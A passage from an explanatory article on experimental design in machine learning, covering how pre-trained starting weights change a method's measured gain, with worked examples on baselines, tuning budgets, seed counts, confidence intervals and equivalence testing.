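| PACS, sketches | 75.9 | 84.1 | 71.1 | 31.2 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 56.8 | 64.1 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| PACS, cartoons | 87.4 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 92.1 |
| Food photographs | 50.3 | 83.6 | 34.3 | 65.9 |

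The adapter's lead of 8 points on PACS sketches becomes a deficit of 40, and its lead of 7 on clip art becomes a deficit of 7. This is the most direct evidence here that a checkpoint's prior exposure to a domain can determine which method performs better. The result makes sense because an adapter that leaves the weights unchanged can do little to correct them.

The result for sketches looks too extreme to take at face value, though. Before fine-tuning, forgetting lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12 points on DomainNet's sketches but by 53 points on the PACS sketches, which it was never trained to forget. It also cut accuracy at recognising models of car from 52.2% to 30.6%. The procedure evidently damaged more than what the network had learned about certain styles, and a damaged checkpoint isn't the same as one that never trained on the domain. On cartoons and food, the adapter stays well ahead.

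Preserving a checkpoint's features can also carry over information about style that a method should ignore. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, found that the image features of three pre-trained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, revealed a lot about an image's domain, while text features revealed almost nothing. They therefore train the image network to match CLIP's fixed text features for each class, without using CLIP's image features as a guide. Their solution still depends on pre-training rather than a return to random weights.

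### Two questions that need different baselines

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. A team wants to know which method to deploy, while a researcher may want to know whether a method itself produces generalisation from the training domains to a new one. Yu and colleagues recommend the most powerful weights available for anyone whose goal is test performance, and weights with less leakage for anyone evaluating how algorithms generalise.

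For deployment, the right baseline is the best checkpoint the team could use, tested with fine-tuning and, where possible, without it. CLIP without fine-tuning beats ERM on both halves of Teterwak and colleagues' test, so a method can beat ERM and still do worse than no fine-tuning at all. Leakage isn't necessarily a fault in deployment. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system trained on everyone in the world, which never has to generalise to a new face and whose users are happy if it works.

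Leakage can still mislead a team whose own data differ from the benchmark's. Without fine-tuning, CLIP correctly classifies 97.0% of PACS images but only 33.2% of the wildlife camera images in Terra Incognita. A team that runs wildlife cameras would learn very little from a ranking on PACS, even if that ranking used the exact checkpoint the team plans to deploy.

A baseline can show whether a method itself produces generalisation only if it contains no information about the test domain. Random weights contain none, and they are suitable when the training domains are large enough for the network to learn properly. They don't allow a fair test of methods designed to work with good features, such as linear probing or last-layer retraining, because a random backbone has no good features. Those methods need a checkpoint whose training data is documented to exclude the test domain. For example,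 Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released CLIP networks trained only on natural images, which a researcher could fine-tune with several methods and test on sketches. When no such checkpoint exists, self-supervised ImageNet weights are a reasonable compromise, but they are trained on the same photographs as the label-based weights, so they can't rule out leakage when the test domain consists of photographs.

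## How should a study control for the starting weights?

To find out whether the starting weights change a method's gain, researchers have to run the method and the baseline from each set of weights and give every run the same chance to do well. Call each pairing of a method (or no method) with a set of starting weights a cell. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write down the question and the smallest difference that would matter.
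2. Train with every method, and with no method, from every set of starting weights.
3. Keep the network, the image size and the task data the same in every cell.
4. Tune each cell separately, with the same search budget.
5. Train until the network stops improving on held-out data, however long that takes from random weights.
6. Use several checkpoints that differ in their pre-training data and objective.
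7. Check whether the pre-training data overlap with the test data.
8. Repeat every cell with several random seeds (a seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the images).
9. Report every cell, including those where the method did badly.

### Choosing the cells

A team that has already picked its checkpoint only needs to compare training with and without the method from that checkpoint. A researcher who wants to claim that pre-training changes a method's gain needs at least four conditions: with and without the method, from both random and pre-trained weights. The 2019 tests of methods for rare classes included only three of these, so their results can't be used to calculate how much pre-training changes the gain.

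Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*, show how to pair the cells. They tested networks that read EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. For ten networks, they compared fine-tuning a published checkpoint with training the same network and final layers from random weights. They did this with six amounts of labelled data, from 2% to 100% of the training set, and kept the validation and test data fixed. For each network and amount of data, they calculated

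benefit of pre-training = average score from pre-trained weights − average score from random weights,

using only tasks with results from both.

Chen and colleagues found that the average benefit of pre-training rose from 0.4% with the least data to 8.2% with all of it. In the 2018 object-detection experiments, pre-training instead helped most when labelled images were scarce. A study with only one amount of data would have missed either pattern. Chen and colleagues did not measure the benefit of a robustness method. To measure how such a method interacts with pre-training, a label-noise study would need to run each cell of their design twice, with and without the method.

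Image size is easy to change by accident. In the continual-learning comparison, the researchers enlarged the CIFAR images only for the pre-trained network. Shahriar (2026), in *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, enlarged them for every network, including those trained from scratch. This takes more computation but rules out image size as an explanation for any difference in results. In a label-noise study, keeping the task data the same also means giving every cell the same wrong labels.

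### Tuning every cell

Tuning can change which method performs better. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and play games from recorded data. With settings based on the original papers, BCQ beat IQL over 49 datasets, but IQL did better after tuning.

They describe 25 to 50 trials per algorithm and dataset as a practical compromise. The best score levels off before the ranking of methods settles, so a search that looks long enough for one method may be too short to compare several.

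The search also has to cover the right values. The 2019 study used a learning rate of 0.1 from scratch and 0.001 for plain fine-tuning, so a range that suits one could easily exclude the other. Omi and colleagues checked their ranges by counting how often a trial had a setting within 5% of the edge of its range. If the best tenth of trials are near an edge much more often than the rest, the range is probably too narrow. In their data, the median difference between the two groups was only 0.1 percentage points.

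An equal tuning budget can mean several things. *SORA* (2026), which proposes an adversarial-training method, gave many of its baselines at least as much tuning time as its own method. That is better than usual, but readers can't easily check hours of work. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which adds a short training phase before a language model's main pre-training, lists four tuned settings for the baseline without that phase and eight for the standard version with it. Eight settings are harder to search than four, so the same number of trials would favour the baseline. Counting trials is still the simplest rule, and researchers can show how much the number of trials matters by reporting each cell's best validation result after 5, 10 and 25 trials.

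A weak baseline makes almost any method look good. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested optimisers that need no hand-picked learning rate. Even the best of these, with their other settings calibrated across many tasks, performed slightly worse than an ordinary optimiser calibrated the same way. They might have looked like an improvement if they had been compared with an untuned baseline.

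### Training long enough from scratch

Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, deliberately gave random weights the longer schedule. An earlier study had found that convolutional networks were much better than Vision Transformers at identifying cell types in microscope images. Graemer and Di Caprio suspected that pre-training explained much of the gap, so they trained one network of each kind from both starts. Pre-trained networks got up to 50 epochs and stopped after 5 without improvement, while the others got up to 200 and stopped after 15. These are the accuracies over three seeds, with standard deviations:

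| Network | Random weights | Pre-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 (convolutional) | 87.99 ± 0.10 | 91.35 ± 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 ± 0.3 | 90.5 ± 0.5 |

Pre-training added about 3 points to each network, far more than the difference between the networks. Graemer and Di Caprio call this estimate conservative because the networks that started from random weights trained for longer. That is fair as far as training length goes, but every network used the same learning rate, 0.0001, and we don't know whether a different rate would have helped the networks that started from random weights more.

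Shahriar measured what extra training buys. The table gives the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network:

| Dataset | Scratch, up to 20 epochs | Scratch, up to 100 epochs | Pre-trained, up to 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.97 | 94.06 | 97.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23 | 76.03 | 86.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.43 | 60.54 | 78.08 |

On CIFAR-100, lengthening the schedule from 20 to 100 epochs cuts the advantage of pre-training from 14.9 points to 10.1, but training takes about five times as long. A study that stopped at 20 epochs would have overstated the advantage by nearly half. The 100-epoch runs started over with a learning rate that fell more slowly, so the difference reflects the whole schedule and not just the 80 extra epochs. Each result comes from a single seed, though a gap of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

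When some labels are wrong, "until it stops improving" has to mean improving on held-out data, with the same stopping rule in every cell.

### Choosing checkpoints and checking for overlap

One checkpoint can't represent pre-training in general, as the 2019 results with Places365 showed. If the budget allows, a study should use several checkpoints that differ in one respect at a time. For a ResNet-50, a useful set would be checkpoints pre-trained on ImageNet with labels, ImageNet without labels, Places365 with labels, and the task's own images without labels. The last uses no extra data, so extra data can't explain any benefit from it.

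Chen and colleagues varied only the amount of pre-training data. They pre-trained one EEG network six times, on 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings. From the smallest amount to the largest, average performance after fine-tuning rose by 6.69 points when the test recordings came from people who were also in the training data, and by 4.22 points when they came from new people.

They also left a result out of their overall comparisons if the pre-training data included the dataset the network was about to learn. Shahriar kept Tiny ImageNet but warned that it comes from ImageNet, which may partly explain why pre-training helped most there. A study can also leak information without any pre-training. Because cells from the same microscope image share its lighting and focus, Graemer and Di Caprio assigned each of their 5,239 images as a whole to training, validation or test.

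### Is the reversal larger than chance?

Hendrycks and colleagues reported four average errors for Forward Correction on CIFAR-100, but not how much the results varied between runs. To show the calculation, we assume five seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 0.8 points among the results in each cell. Neither number comes from the study. Each seed requires training 11 networks, one for each corruption strength.

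The standard error of one cell's average is 0.8/√5, or 0.36. A gain is the difference between two averages, and the interaction combines all four:

standard error of a gain = √(0.8²/5 + 0.8²/5) = 0.51

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 0.8²/5) = 0.72.

For a 95% interval, we go 2.12 standard errors either way. (This comes from the *t* distribution with 16 degrees of freedom, four from each cell.)

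| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(scratch) | 55.4 − 52.6 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 1.7 to 3.9 |
| G(pre-trained) | 39.1 − 42.8 | −3.7 | 0.51 | −4.8 to −2.6 |
| Interaction | −3.7 − 2.8 | −6.5 | 0.72 | −8.0 to −5.0 |

Under these assumptions, the results would support a reversal, because one gain is clearly above zero and the other is clearly below. The interaction alone isn't enough, because it would also be −6.5 if the gain fell from 10 points to 3.5, even though the method would then help from both sets of starting weights.

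If the standard deviation were 2.5, the interaction would run from −11.2 to −1.8, which still excludes zero, but G(scratch) would run from −0.6 to 6.2. We could then say that Forward's gain is smaller after pre-training than from scratch, but not that Forward helps from scratch, so we couldn't call it a reversal. The scratch gain can no longer be distinguished from zero once the standard deviation reaches about 2.1. The same rule applies when two methods seem to swap ranks, with the difference between the methods replacing the gain.

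These intervals cover only the variation between seeds, not the effects of the unequal learning rates in the 2019 runs or of using another checkpoint.

If the spreads differ between cells, each cell contributes its own variance divided by its own number of seeds. In the single-cell study, EfficientNet-B5 leads ViT-B/16 by 0.2 points from random weights and by 0.85 from pre-trained weights. The interaction is about 0.66, and its standard error is

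√[(0.10² + 0.3² + 0.18² + 0.5²)/3] = 0.36.

An interval of two standard errors includes zero, so there is no good evidence that pre-training widened the lead.

Pairing the runs by seed can make the intervals narrower. If each seed gives every cell the same wrong labels, we can calculate the gain for each seed and use the standard deviation of those gains. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each gain in the worked example would drop from 0.51 to 0.36. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) applies a bootstrap (repeated random resampling) to such differences when a team can run only about three seeds, but three numbers give a poor estimate of the spread however we resample them.

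### How many seeds?

For unpaired runs, the usual formula for the number of seeds per cell needed to detect a gain of size Δ is

*n* = 2σ²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² is about 7.85. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning, where σ was about 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain needed 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99.

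Detecting an interaction takes twice as many seeds per cell as detecting a gain of the same size, because four averages contribute to its error instead of two. With a standard deviation of 0.8, a 1-point gain requires about 11 seeds in each of two cells, or 22 runs, while a 1-point interaction requires about 21 in each of four cells, or 84 runs. Studies will often have too few runs to detect small interactions.

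*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating σ from a pilot with, say, ten seeds. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) found that using the pilot's estimate directly often led to too few runs, and that using an upper confidence limit on the variance worked better.

Testing the same networks again is a poor substitute for training new ones. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a comparison of game-playing agents, calculated that detecting a 5-point difference would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per agent and still take 36 with three. Scoring each run only as a success or failure would require many more seeds, with 93 needed to detect even a 10-point difference in the share of successful runs.

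What each seed changes also matters. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured several sources of variation on five tasks by changing one at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the training and test data caused the most variance. Random initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and random choices in the tuning search caused about as much as the initial weights. Researchers should therefore let each seed change the data split, the data order and the other random choices. But a new seed doesn't change the checkpoint, so repeated seeds can't show how results vary between checkpoints.

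In simulations based on those tasks, comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating how often one run of the method would beat one run of the baseline, with 75% as the threshold for a meaningful improvement. If each cell has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 75% threshold corresponds to a true gain of about 0.8 points.

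### Showing that a gain has vanished

A method may still help even if the interval for its gain includes zero, because the study may have had too few runs to detect the gain. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers first choose a margin around zero that is too small to matter. They can claim that the gain is negligible only if its 90% interval lies entirely inside that margin.

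Forward's gain on CIFAR-10 after pre-training was 0.2 points. With the same assumed spread and five seeds, the 90% interval would run from about −0.7 to 1.1. With a margin of 1 point either way, the test would narrowly fail, so the study couldn't claim that the gain had vanished.

Knopov and Shvai had run into this problem in an earlier study by Knopov. Two training methods had AUROC scores within 0.006 of each other (on a scale from 0 to 1), but with two runs per method the test couldn't show that the methods were equal to within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that the design had only about a 3% chance of showing this. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method.

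### Uncertainty for a rank correlation

Studies that compare whole leaderboards often give a single rank correlation, *r*. For *n* methods, a rough 95% interval comes from converting *r* to

*z* = ½ log[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)],

adding and subtracting 1.96 × √[1.06/(*n* − 3)], and converting the two ends back. In the domain-generalisation comparison of ten algorithms, the lowest and highest correlations with the leaderboard from random weights were 0.261 and 0.600. Their intervals are −0.46 to 0.77 and −0.07 to 0.90, which overlap heavily.

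This formula assumes the methods are a random sample, which they never are, so it helps to recompute the correlation with each one left out in turn. Across Shahriar's nine pre-trained networks, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet accuracy is 0.77. ResNet18 ranks fourth on one dataset and eighth on the other, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.90.

Variation between seeds also changes the methods' ranks. To measure this, researchers can resample each cell's results at random with replacement, recalculate the averages and the correlation, and repeat a few thousand times. They should also split the seeds in half, build a leaderboard from each half using the *same* starting weights, and correlate the two. If that correlation is only 0.7, a correlation of 0.6 between leaderboards from different starting weights is little evidence that the weights matter.

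### Counting the runs

Suppose a label-noise study compares three methods and a baseline that uses none of them, starting from random weights and from each of four checkpoints, at three noise levels. If each of the 60 combinations gets 25 tuning trials and five final runs with different seeds, the study needs 1,500 tuning runs and 300 final runs. Tuning separately for each seed would raise the total from 1,800 runs to 7,800.

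Bouthillier and colleagues give good reasons not to retune the hyperparameters for every repeat. For *k* repeats and *T* tuning trials, tuning each time takes about *k* × *T* runs, while tuning once takes about *k* + *T*. For 100 repeats, tuning each time took 1,070 hours and tuning once took 21. Reusing one set of tuned values leaves an error that more seeds can't remove, because the single search may have found unusually good or bad values. When they tuned only once, varying everything else at random gave a much better estimate than varying only the initial weights, which is the more common practice.

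| Design | Options × starting weights | Noise levels | Tuning runs | Final runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 × 5 | 3 | 1,500 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Reduced | 3 × 3 | 2, tuned at one | 225 | 90 | 315 |
| Smallest | 2 × 2 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

"Options" counts using no method as one option. Most of the reduction in work in the reduced design comes from tuning at only one noise level, which is a risk if the best settings change with the noise. The smallest design still gives both gains and the interaction. Tuning only the networks trained from scratch and reusing their settings for fine-tuning would take less work, but it would be a mistake because it could create the reversal that the study is looking for.

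The number of final runs isn't unusual. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) used 630 runs across nine datasets, seven methods and ten seeds.

Counting runs also overstates how much compute extra checkpoints need. With the 2019 schedules of 100 epochs from scratch and ten for fine-tuning, the smallest design takes 6,000 epochs from scratch and 600 from the checkpoint. A second ready-made checkpoint would add another 600 epochs, raising the total by 9%. A team that has completed the scratch runs therefore has little reason to test only one checkpoint.

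For each cell, the final table should give the average error, the standard deviation, the number of seeds, the chosen settings and the epoch at which training stopped. It should also include results at each noise level. Graemer and Di Caprio also ask researchers who publish benchmarks to state what data each network was pre-trained on and how they split the task data.

### When training from scratch costs too much

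Hardly anyone can train a large language model from random weights for a single comparison, and one trained only on the task's own data usually wouldn't be a useful baseline. Researchers can still test several pre-trained checkpoints and limit their claims to those. They would need to train models from random weights to claim that pre-training has made a method unnecessary, but not to report that the method helped on four of the five checkpoints they tested.

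Studies of smaller language models can account for the pre-training seed by using the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT that were each pre-trained with a different seed. Knopov and Shvai used them as one of their test cases. The accompanying Multi-Bootstrap procedure resamples the pre-training seeds and the test examples together, so the resulting interval reflects variation in both. But all 25 copies were pre-trained on the same data with the same objective, so they can't show how a method would do on a model where either was different.

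The sample size for a claim about checkpoints in general is the number of checkpoints. Suppose a method gains 4 points on one checkpoint, gains 1 on a second and loses 2 on a third, each averaged over five seeds. The average gain is 1 point, but with only three checkpoints its 95% interval runs from about −6.5 to 8.5. Even if the 15 runs measured each gain precisely, they provide almost no information about the gain on a fourth checkpoint. Reporting the three gains separately is better than reporting only their average.

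A team can also run the full comparison on a model small enough to train from scratch. This can show whether the starting weights and the method interact at that size, but the team would still need to test the method on larger checkpoints before recommending it for them.
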